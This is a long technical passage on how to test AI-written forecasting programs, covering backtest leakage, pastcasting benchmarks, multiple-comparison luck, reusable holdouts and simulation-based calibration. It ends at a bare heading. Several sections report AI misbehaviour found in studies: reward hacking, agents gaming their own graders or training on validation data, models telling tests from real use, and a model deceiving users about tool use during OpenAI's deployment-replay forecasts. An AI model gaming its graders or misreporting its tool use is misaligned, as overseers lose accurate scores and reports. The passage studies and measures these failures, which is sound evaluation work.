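Another approach is to train a language model only on text from before a chosen date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues trained a series of these models, each with a different cutoff date, and used them to predict next-day stock returns from financial news. A trading strategy based on the predictions did about as well, for the risk it took, as one based on a much larger ordinary model. This suggests that knowledge of the future gave the ordinary model only a modest advantage on that task. The method needs accurate dates for the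 training text. It also produces weaker models, because less text survives from earlier years, so it can't test the strongest forecasters as they are.

The generator's memory of past events can also affect the flu programs. A language model trained on reports of the severe winter of 2024–25 might write a program that tends to predict a rise. The damage is limited because a function with three or four constants can't store the outcomes of 25 separate weeks, but it can easily store that one winter was bad. The backtest least exposed to this problem uses a season that ended after the generator's release.

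### Benchmarks that replay the news

Pastcasting means asking a model to "forecast" events that have already happened. *Bench to the Future* (2025), from the forecasting company FutureSearch, pairs each of hundreds of settled questions with tens of thousands of stored web pages, which the model searches instead of the live web. The company reported results comparable to those from forecasts made with the live web on questions that were still open, which is the most important comparison for this kind of test.

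A stored collection limits the forecaster to what its creators thought to save. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tries to remove this limit with an archive that agents can research more freely. The benchmark has 287 questions in nine domains, from finance to weather. Its creators can generate new questions for any date, which helps them ask about events later than the models' training data. They tested agents built on eight leading models. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5, whether or not they could search.

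Even a good forecaster can score worse than a constant forecast of 0.5 on a quarter of the questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 75% to one side of every question, that side loses a quarter of the time. On those questions the forecaster's Brier score is 0.75² = 0.56, against 0.25 for the constant forecast. The average score over all the questions is more informative.

*FutureSim* (2026) replays the news in order, letting agents read only articles published on or before the current simulated date. The answers to its 330 questions became known between January 1 and March 28, 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of the models tested. Agents can keep notes and run code, so the benchmark also tests how they revise their views as news arrives. The questions come from news articles, so they are exposed to the selection problem that Paleka and colleagues describe.

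Even a backtest with no leaks can mislead if all its questions come from one period. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. A forecaster that treated one result as certain had roughly an even chance of a very high score, and a better chance of ranking first than one that reported honest probabilities. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several periods with different cutoff dates, so that one lucky bet can't determine the whole score. Matching the crowd's accuracy may also show little about a model's own ability because, as they point out, the model may have copied human forecasts, which are often online long before a question closes.

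Developers also want to train models on backtests, which is also an aim of *Forecast-Dojo* (2026). Paleka and colleagues warn that each training question gives the model information about the period. For example, training on the result of an election gives the model clues about who won the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then practises only short-range forecasts, because its training always covers events up to the day before.

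Paleka and colleagues argue that a reader can't tell how much of a score comes from forecasting and how much from shortcuts. They do not claim that leakage explains the good results that others have reported, and they had no proof that correcting the flaws would lower any particular score.

### Google's programs for COVID-19 and flu

The most thorough test so far of AI-written forecasting programs comes from Google, which backtested its system on one winter and ran it live in the next. The system, which Aygün and colleagues call Empirical Research Assistance, keeps every program it has written in a tree. To choose the next one to edit, it calculates a value for each:

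rank score + (1/n) × √N / (1 + V)

Programs that performed better have a higher rank score. Here n is the number of programs so far, V is the number of visits to the program being scored, and N is the total number of visits across the tree. Each program starts with one visit and gains another whenever the system adds a program anywhere below it. With 100 programs and 400 total visits, the second term is 0.10 for a program with one visit and 0.01 for a program with 19. This gives new programs a chance even if they rank somewhat lower, and lets the system return to an old version when a series of edits stops helping.

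Aygün and colleagues compared this search with taking the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the same language model. On a flu forecasting task where lower scores are better, the search scored 72.70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the best separate attempt scored 92.39. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best separate attempt did nearly as well as the search, scoring 85.03 to the search's 84.56. These scores come from the validation data, which the system used to choose programs, so they are better evidence of how well the search works than of how well its programs forecast.

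For COVID-19, the comparison was the CDC's ensemble, a combination of outside teams' forecasts like the one for flu. The teams forecast hospital admissions as a set of ranges, and the CDC's rule for grading them is the weighted interval score. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the contribution to the score is

(α/2) × (u − l) + the distance by which the outcome misses the range.

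The score penalises both wide ranges and misses. For example, an 80% range of 900 to 1,300 has α = 0.2 and contributes 40 if the outcome is 1,100 and 140 if the outcome is 1,400. The full score adds the contributions of 11 ranges to half the error of the middle forecast, then divides the total by 11.5. It is measured in admissions, and lower is better.

Aygün and colleagues repeated the search for each forecasting period of the 2024–25 season. Each time, the system trained programs on data from August 2020 onwards, selected one by its score on the latest six weeks, and used it to forecast the period that followed. Over the season, Google's forecasts had an average score of 26, about 10% better than the CDC ensemble's 29 (lower is better).

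The comparison was not quite fair. Aygün and colleagues used the admissions data as they stood on May 1, 2025, for the whole season, and they acknowledge that this ignores any differences from the data available on each forecast date. The CDC's teams had to work from the figures as first published. The backtest can't show how much of the 10% comes from that advantage.

The paper's other main claim, that 14 of its strategies beat the CDC's ensemble, rests on much less data, from only three weeks in April 2025. The 14 were ten hybrids, one model that the system rebuilt from a short public description, and three programs based on ideas from other AI research tools. Six of the eight rebuilt models did better than the originals, and 11 of the 26 hybrids beat both parent models. Three weeks in one spring can't show how a program would handle a winter peak, and because the test compared many candidates,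 some of the 14 may have beaten the ensemble by luck. The most common ingredients of the successful hybrids were a model of historical averages and a model of recent trends, which the toy function chance_of_rise also combines.

Google then entered the live forecasts for 2025–26, where revised data and remembered outcomes could not improve its results. Google Research reports that it submitted flu forecasts every week from November, for every state and up to four weeks ahead, and later added COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). A February chart from the CDC (2026) includes Google's entry among other teams' flu forecasts. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that a combination of the AI-written models consistently matched or outperformed the CDC's ensembles for all three diseases,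 including RSV, for which the system had little past data.

The ensemble is a demanding comparison because *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that the CDC's flu ensemble ranked among the best forecasts every year, while no single type of model did consistently well. The live result covers one season and comes from the team that built the system, joined by Nicholas Reich, who runs public leaderboards for these forecasts. But Google submitted the forecasts before the outcomes existed, so other researchers can check the scores. The live season makes it much less likely that the earlier 10% was only an effect of revised data.

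Martinson and colleagues also used backtests to study the system, changing one part at a time. They report that scoring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task better. An ordinary average of interval scores gives a large state far more weight than a small one, because errors there involve more patients. On a logarithmic scale, a prediction that is 10% too high counts about the same in every state.

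### Withholding the worst storms

A backtest can withhold a kind of event from the procedure, as well as a period of time. This matters because forecasts often fail in extreme conditions. In the CDC's evaluation of the 2023–24 flu season, the forecasters' 95% ranges did worst on December 30, 2023, around the peak of hospital admissions. A good average over the season can conceal poor forecasts in the week when hospitals most need them.

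Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with a weather model in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained a version of FourCastNet, a neural network that learns to forecast from decades of past weather, on data with no tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. They then tested it on category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated them, so it had not learned from weaker storms how strong ones develop. A random split would have put storms of every strength in both the training and test data, hiding this weakness.

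Another version was trained on data that included strong storms in some ocean basins but none in one basin. It could still forecast strong storms in that basin with some skill. The model could therefore apply what it had learned in one place to another, but not to storms stronger than any in its training data. Knowing this is much more useful than knowing an average error when deciding whether to trust such a model to forecast a record-breaking hurricane.

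The same design works for the flu programs. The tester can withhold the most severe winter from the generator, generate the programs again and test them on that winter. The tester can also withhold one state, or every week in which admissions more than doubled. The severe winter has to be missing from everything that shaped the programs, including the scores that guided the search. This is hard to guarantee if the language model behind the generator was trained on text about that winter.

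### Replaying recorded requests

Past data can also supply realistic inputs for a system that has no record of its own. A company about to release a new language model has millions of conversations that people held with the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these conversations. The researchers take a random sample, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply, which no user receives. Automatic graders then count the replies that contain misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The count is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

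The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI says it removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. For the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised the forecasts after the release because they had improved the method, but no one on the team had yet looked at the real outcomes.

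The results were mixed. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older method, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, was right in 7 of the 13. Williams and colleagues had also predicted that replay would beat the assumption that nothing changes from one model to the next, but the data did not support this. Many of the rates had barely moved, which made that assumption hard to beat.

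The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live conditions, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Before testing a new version of any procedure, a tester can run the old version through the replay and check that the results match what it did in real use.

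Replay has an advantage over invented test questions, which models can often recognise as tests. When the researchers asked a model to pick out tests, it labelled 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real ones. The figure was at least 98.9% for traditional test sets.

Replaying an agent's work is harder when the agent edits files or sends requests to other computers. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using saved code, records of past responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones was wrong 49.5% of the time when the simulator had these resources, about the same as guessing, and 11.6% of the time when it did not. Read-only access prevents an agent from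 changing a remote system, but a request can still carry information out.

A recorded conversation also can't show how the user would have answered the new model, because the user's next recorded message responds to the old model's reply. The method therefore stops after one new reply. It can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

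Replay could be more informative for a forecasting service that answers users' questions than it was for OpenAI. Events have since settled many of the old questions, so the tester can grade the new procedure's answers as well as look for misbehaviour. Users asked the questions before the outcomes were known, so the wording wasn't influenced by hindsight. The tester still has to include the questions that remain open when counting how many the procedure can handle, and to make sure that the new model had no access to the outcomes.

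## How much a good test score proves

Even if the backtest has no leaks, the program with the best Brier score among the 500 flu programs may have come first through skill, luck or both, and the tester can't tell which from the score alone. The more programs the generator submits, the luckier the top scorer is likely to have been.

### The luckiest of 500 programs

In the worst case, all 500 programs are exactly as good as the baseline. The test has 200 independent questions, as many as eight winters of 25 Mondays would provide if the weeks did not affect one another. On each question, the tester subtracts the program's Brier score from the baseline's. Suppose these differences average zero in the long run and have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, of 0.2.

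The average of 200 differences also varies by chance, but much less. Its standard deviation, known as the standard error, is

0.2 / √200 ≈ 0.014.

A single program picked in advance would therefore seldom seem better than the baseline by more than 0.028. The best of 500 is another matter. If someone draws 500 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the largest is about 3.04 on average. If the programs' luck is independent too, the top one will seem to beat the baseline by about

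3.04 × 0.014 ≈ 0.043

with no real advantage. Against a baseline score of 0.24, that looks like a skill of 18%. About 25 of the 500 programs would also pass a significance test that a worthless program passes only 5% of the time.

This false advantage grows slowly with the number of programs. If the searches scored 50,000 independent worthless programs on the same questions, the best would seem better by about 0.060. Using 800 questions instead of 200 would halve both figures.

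The tester can detect the false advantage by grading the winner on a fresh holdout, which is data kept away from the generator and used only for grading. The winner's luck on the original 200 questions doesn't carry over to 200 new ones, so its expected advantage falls from 0.043 to zero. Its measured advantage on the new questions will be between −0.028 and 0.028 about 95% of the time.

In practice, some programs will be better than others, so picking the top scorer still makes sense, but the tester should discount its score. If the programs' true advantages follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and each measured advantage has standard error s, then on average a share τ²/(τ² + s²) of a program's measured advantage is real. With τ and s both at 0.014, the best of 500 programs would have a measured advantage of about 0.061, and about half of that would remain on new questions.

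### Programs that resemble one another

The 500 programs would not really have independent luck. They come from the same generator and use the same data, so a surprising week tends to hurt many of them at once. If every pair of programs has a correlation of ρ between their scores, the best program's expected false advantage shrinks to

√(1 − ρ) × 0.043.

That is 0.030 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.014 for a correlation of 0.9. But the shared luck remains, and at a correlation of 0.9 it typically moves all 500 programs up or down by about 0.013 relative to the baseline. A tester could therefore mistake a favourable set of weeks for a good generator.

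Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. A standard calculation guarantees, with 95% confidence, that 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 classifiers to within one percentage point. Allowing for the similarity between classifiers raises that number about fourfold. Both figures assume that nobody used the test results to design the classifiers.

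### A search that learns from its scores

A generator does use test results to design programs. Each score affects which programs it edits next, so chance advantages can accumulate.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly this can go with an attack on the public leaderboard of a prediction contest:

1. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers.
2. The attacker keeps every set that the leaderboard scores as right at least half the time.
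3. For each question, the attacker gives the answer that most of the kept sets give.

Each kept set has slightly more right answers than wrong ones on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 500 submissions and 200 flu questions, an attacker who has never looked at any flu data would get about 80% of those questions right with the vote, but only half of any others. For k submissions and n questions, the false advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n). If the attacker had to choose all the submissions in advance, the false advantage would grow only in proportion to √(log k / n).

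Ordinary analysis can unintentionally have a similar effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training rows and 10,000 holdout rows. As in Yang and colleagues' example of leakage, each row had 10,000 columns of random numbers and a random label. The analyst kept the columns whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout instead of the about 50% expected by chance, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the columns.

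### An untouched holdout and a count of the trials

The simplest remedy is a holdout that nobody uses until the end. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping it in a "vault". For the flu programs, the tester could give the generator six winters of data and withhold the other two.

The tester should use the holdout on only one program, or very few, because its two winters contain just 50 questions. If the tester used them to choose among ten equally good finalists, the top scorer would seem to beat the baseline by about 0.044, as much as the top scorer of 500 did on 200 questions. A tester who sends a failed program back for repairs needs a new holdout for the repaired version.

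If data are too scarce for a holdout, the tester can require a higher score instead. The Bonferroni correction sets that score by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of programs. To keep the chance of any false winner below 5%, each of the 500 programs must pass a test that a worthless program would pass once in 10,000 tries. That requires an advantage of 3.72 standard errors, or 0.053. The correction is valid for correlated programs, although it is then stricter than necessary. It does not cover programs that the generator wrote after seeing scores on the same questions.

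Investors have the same problem, because a computer can try thousands of trading rules on one price history. They often judge a rule by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the variability of the returns. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct the ratio for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. The correction compares the winner with the best result expected from N worthless rules, instead of with zero. For independent trials, that expected best is approximately

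(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

standard deviations, where γ ≈ 0.577, e ≈ 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(x) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it. For N = 500 the formula gives 3.05, close to the exact 3.04.

A flu program with a measured advantage of 0.06 would be 4.2 standard errors above zero but only 1.2 above 0.043. It would easily pass the Bonferroni test, which checks for any advantage above zero. A calculation like Bailey and López de Prado's would give about 88% confidence, because it checks whether the true advantage is greater than 0.043. Harvey and Liu (2013) take a related approach in *Backtesting*, calculating how much to reduce a reported Sharpe ratio (the "haircut").

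The tester can also check how often the winner on half the data does badly on the other half. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight winters. For each choice, the tester finds the program that scores best on those four winters and looks up its rank on the remaining four. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of the 70 cases in which that program ranks below the median. With 500 equally good programs, this probability would be about 50%. The course chapter *Backtesting and Validation* teaches students to reject anything above 5%, a rule it credits to Bailey and others.

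A correction for the number of trials has to count the failed trials too. Bailey and López de Prado note that researchers and investors tend to report only positive outcomes. A full count should be easier to get for an AI generator, because its software can log every program it submits.

### Giving the generator less feedback

A generator that runs a long search needs some feedback on every candidate. The tester can limit how much it learns from each answer. Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder rule, the grader stores the best score so far and handles each new program as follows:

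1. It scores the program on the hidden questions.
2. If the program beats the best score by more than a fixed margin, the grader rounds the new score to a multiple of the margin, publishes it and stores it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, the grader publishes the old best score again.

For most submissions, the participant then learns only that the submission was not clearly better. With a suitable margin, the error in the published score is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), no matter how the participant chooses the submissions.

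Another version of the rule automatically sets the margin at s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question score differences between the new program and the best one so far, and n is the number of questions. With s = 0.2 and 200 questions, the margin is 0.014. A small edit to a good program changes fewer forecasts than a large one, so s is lower and a smaller improvement is enough.

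Blum and Hardt tried the random-answer attack on 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard quickly became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions to a photo contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's own, so the protection had little downside.

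The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If 500 flu searches have separate Ladders but exchange results, each search is in effect another account.

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. It compares a program's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the gap is below a slightly randomised threshold, Thresholdout returns the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. After it has returned a fixed number of these noisy holdout scores, it stops returning scores altogether. In the simulation with random labels, a threshold of 0.04 prevented the false 63% result.

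The guarantees behind these methods require far more data than the flu test has. With 500 submissions and 200 questions, (log k / n)^(1/3) is 0.31, more than the baseline's Brier score. The full bound also includes a constant. Thresholdout's main theorem would require more than six million holdout cases to guarantee errors below 0.05 on 500 queries with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulation and did not intend the theorem's values for direct use. So a tester with 200 questions can use either method to slow overfitting, but still needs an untouched holdout at the end.

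Experiments with AI agents suggest that a generator can do well with very little feedback. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told agents only whether each model had improved on the best so far. On all eight tasks, which ranged from census data to language modelling, these agents did at least as well on holdout data as agents that saw full scores.

Such short answers also limit overfitting, because few different sequences of them are possible. If an agent can make T submissions, there are at most N = C(T − 1, j − 1) possible histories up to its jth improvement, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a failure probability of δ allotted to that improvement, the measured error is within

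√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

of the true error. For 50 submissions, 5,000 hidden cases and a total failure probability of 5% split over seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 200 cases, it would be 12 and 23 points.

### What happened when people reused test data

People have reused test data for years, and it has done less harm than it could in theory. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). During a contest, Kaggle shows entrants their scores on a public part of the test data. The final ranking uses a private part, so overfitting would make the public scores better than the private ones. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, which the researchers examined most closely, the public and private scores agreed well. Even among the top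 submissions, any overfitting typically raised public accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Three contests were clear exceptions. One had not divided its data randomly between the public and private parts. Another had about 4,000 test cases, but from only seven people. The third had 90 public cases. By contrast, the four accuracy contests with the most submissions had between about 3,000 and 530,000 public cases. A backtest on 200 flu weeks from eight winters is more like the exceptions, so the good record on Kaggle is weak reassurance about its score.

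The evidence from ImageNet is similar. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that models kept nearly the same ranking when researchers tested them on new images. Their accuracy dropped, however, so the old test was a better guide to how the models ranked than to how accurate they would be on new images.

Researchers have offered several explanations for this robustness. Mania and colleagues point to the similarity between models. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder rule. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 cases, so luck has little effect on scores when nobody designs models around the results.

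Automatic tuning of a model's settings has a more mixed record. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of tuning runs. In the rest it was usually mild, but Bertran and colleagues point out that some runs ended with settings that did worse on new data than the defaults.

### Agents that overfit or game their graders

An AI agent can try many more candidates than a human contestant, and if it grades its own work, its mistakes can corrupt the scores. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that compete in past Kaggle contests. When the agents split the data and reported their own scores, their average percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. When the system instead fixed the splits, hid the answers and graded every program, the average rank improved from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same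 period.

The improved version used 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final program. Using the same 10% for both worked almost as well. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent grading caused most of the earlier trouble, and that the agents had not memorised the test data. They also found that bugs in agents' grading code could produce perfect scores regardless of the data, which ruined the rest of the search. They warn that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

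Agents can overfit severely when the set-up encourages it. In a stress test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. The researchers checked 102 models that had each set a new best score. For 38 of them, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained on the validation data.

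The same study tested a way to catch such cases. A language model summarises the winning strategy in at most 128 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A fresh agent then tries to reproduce the result from only the summary and the training data. The agent failed to do so for all 38 overfitted models and for only 6 of the other 64. The overfitting in this test was extreme, so the method may miss milder cases. It is still easy enough to try on the best flu program, by giving a new generator a short description of the program and comparing the scores.

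A tester can also track the improvement on validation data minus the improvement on test data, as *FML-bench* (2026) does for research agents. A positive difference is a sign of overfitting.

The generator itself needs a separate test if its developers have tuned it on a benchmark. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares successive versions of an agent on benchmarks not used to select them, including one on weather forecasting, and measures reward hacking separately.

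### How many questions a comparison needs

Before running a test, the tester should check that it has enough questions to detect a difference worth caring about. Suppose that two programs answer the same questions, the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of σ, and one program is truly better by d. The number of independent questions needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/d² ≈ 7.85 σ²/d².

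Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the programs are equally good, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d. With σ = 0.2, detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes 785 questions, or 31 winters of weekly forecasts. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes 3,140 questions. A test with 200 questions can reliably detect only an advantage of about 0.04, assuming a single comparison planned in advance.

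Both programs should answer the same questions, because hard weeks then affect both scores and largely cancel out. If two programs are so alike that σ is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the tester needs a quarter as many questions, or about 196 to detect an advantage of 0.02.

Forecasting every state separately adds fewer questions than it seems to. Fifty states and 25 weeks give 1,250 forecasts per winter, but flu often rises in many states at once. If the score differences for any two states in the same week have a correlation of r, the 1,250 forecasts are worth

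1,250 / (1 + 49r)

independent ones. With r = 0.3, that is about 80, even before allowing for the similarity between one week and the next.

### When no failure has appeared

Some failures are rare but serious, such as forecasting a 1% chance that admissions will rise just before they double. These may barely change an average score, so the tester should count them separately. If a program fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

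So after 3,000 runs without a failure, a program's true failure rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a service that ran the program every day for 1,000 hospitals would average one failure a day. After the flu test's 200 questions without a failure, the rate could still be 1.5%.

The runs have to be independent and resemble real use. Running chance_of_rise 3,000 times on the same table gives the same answer every time, so it counts as only one run. The rule also assumes that the tester chose the program before seeing its test results. If 500 programs each fail on 1% of questions, about 67 of them will answer 200 questions without a failure. A tester who keeps only those 67 will still have programs that fail on 1% of questions.

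### Ranges with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction sets the width of a range by ranking past errors. Suppose a program forecasts weekly admissions, and the tester has data from 99 past weeks that were not used to build it. The tester sorts the sizes of the program's errors in those weeks from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 240 admissions, a new forecast of 1,000 becomes a range of 760 to 1,240.

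The guarantee requires past and future weeks to be exchangeable, which real flu weeks are not. If they were, the new error would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size, so it would have at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th-smallest past error. This would be true even for a bad program, but its ranges would be wide.

Even then, the guarantee would apply only to the average over all weeks. If 80% of weeks are quiet, ranges that contain the outcome in 97.5% of quiet weeks and only 60% of busy weeks still have 90% coverage overall.

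Choosing among programs can also undermine this guarantee. If the tester calculates ranges for all 500 programs and picks the program with the narrowest ranges, its errors were probably small partly by luck, so its ranges will tend to be too narrow for new weeks. The tester should choose the program first, then set its ranges using weeks that had no influence on the choice.

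## Tests on invented data and tests of consistency

A backtest needs a record of past outcomes, which some important questions lack. For example, no hospital has data on a flu strain that hasn't appeared yet, and nobody can grade a forecast for 2040 today. For such questions, a tester can invent cases and set the right answers in advance. The tester can also ask the procedure several related questions and check whether the answers could all be true at once.

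### Cases with a known probability

Real data show whether admissions rose, but not how likely a rise was. If the tester's software generates data in which admissions rise with probability 0.6, the tester can compare a forecast directly with 0.6. This removes most of the luck from grading. Suppose one program returns 0.6 for such weeks and another returns 0.7. Telling them apart by their Brier scores takes about 750 independent weeks, or 30 winters of weekly forecasts, while comparing them with the true probability takes only one week.

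Invented cases also rule out one kind of leakage, because a language model can't have memorized the outcome of something that never happened. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version of the test. The model receives a table of invented past cases, each with yes-or-no features and an outcome, and estimates the chance of a positive outcome for a new case. The researchers built tables for 49 different true probabilities. They presented the rows in five random orders and averaged the answers to reduce the effect of row order.

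A richer test uses a simulated world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and answer questions about later turns, such as whether one civilization will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. The software then runs the game forward and grades the forecasts. It can also copy a saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and run the copy to grade what-if forecasts that nobody could grade in the real world.

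So far, the benchmark grades each forecast against a single continuation of the game. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the game from the same position many times with different random numbers and grading against the share of replays in which the event happens. With 1,000 replays, that share would normally be within about three percentage points of the true chance.

### A simulated winter with a new strain

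A simulator for the flu programs needs two parts. One models how the virus spreads through an invented population and which infected people are admitted to hospital. The other models which hospitals report on time. Together they produce the true admissions and the incomplete table that a program would receive each Monday.

A simulator can test the programs on events that have never happened, whereas withholding a severe winter from the generator tests them only on a past event. Suppose that a new strain evades existing immunity and admissions climb steeply in October, in a week when they rose in only 30% of past years. A computer failure also removes 40% of the latest week's admissions from the table, so it shows 780 when true admissions have risen from 1,000 to 1,300. The tester replays the simulation 1,000 times from that Monday, and admissions rise again in 970 of the replays.

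The short function chance_of_rise returns 0.26. If the tester repeats the week without the reporting failure, the function returns 0.47. The missing reports therefore cause part of the error, and the function's reliance on past Octobers causes much of the rest. The function is also wrong when reporting recovers. If true admissions fall from 1,000 to 900 while the count in the table rises from 600 to 900, it returns 0.55, compared with 0.31 from complete data. One possible repair is to give the program the share of hospitals that reported each week.

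A fairer target than the 0.97 from the replays is the share of rises among all simulated Mondays with a similar table. The replays start from the true state of the epidemic, but the program has only the table, and a drop from 1,000 to 780 usually means that admissions are falling. The share of rises depends on how often the simulated hospitals fail to report, which the tester has to decide.

Epidemiologists tested forecasting methods on invented data in the Ebola Forecasting Challenge, which began in June 2015. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* explains that the West African epidemic had ended in most places by then, so the challenge used simulated data designed to mimic it. According to *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations*, the four invented epidemics differed in data quality, people's behaviour and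 the measures taken against the disease. In one, cases dipped temporarily although the outbreak was not under control, which is a good test of whether a method wrongly predicts the end of an epidemic whenever cases dip.

Simulation also supplies more test cases. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* compares forecasting methods on many simulated epidemics as well as on real mpox data from five cities, because individual epidemics provide too few examples to show reliably which method is better.

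### Simulation-based calibration

Some forecasting programs first estimate a quantity that nobody can observe, such as how many people each infected person infects. They start with a prior, which is a distribution of values considered plausible before seeing any data, and update it with the data. They often express the result as a set of random draws. If 20% of the draws are above 1.5, the program gives a 20% chance that the true value is above 1.5. A bug in this calculation can go unnoticed when the program runs on real data, because nobody knows the true value.

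Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a way to find such bugs:

1. Draw a "true" value at random from the program's prior.
2. Simulate a winter of data using that value.
3. Give the program only the data, and collect 99 draws from its answer.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws are below the true value. This rank is between 0 and 99.
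5. Repeat all the steps a few hundred times and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the program works correctly, the true value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the draws, so the plot is flat apart from chance variation. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per bar, so a plot with 20 bars requires about 400 simulations.

The shape of the plot helps identify the bug. High bars at both ends mean the program's ranges are too narrow, because the true value falls near or beyond the edge of the draws too often. A hump in the middle means the ranges are too wide. If the bars get higher towards the right, the estimates are too low.

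A test with a single true value can't replace this procedure. Talts and colleagues describe how a correct program can appear to miss that value when the data are unusual, while a faulty program that assumes far too much variation can appear to recover it.

The basic method can't detect a program that ignores the data and returns draws from its prior. The true values come from the same prior, so the plot is still flat. Modrák (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fixes this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data. The likelihood, which measures how probable the simulated data would be if a given draw were the true value, is especially useful.

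Even with this fix, a flat plot shows only that the program correctly calculates what its assumptions imply. To test the assumptions, the tester can simulate data from a different process and measure how far the plot departs from flat. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) proposes using this to compare how well different models perform when their assumptions are wrong. For flu, the tester could simulate a strain that spreads faster than anything in the program's prior.

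### What a simulator leaves out

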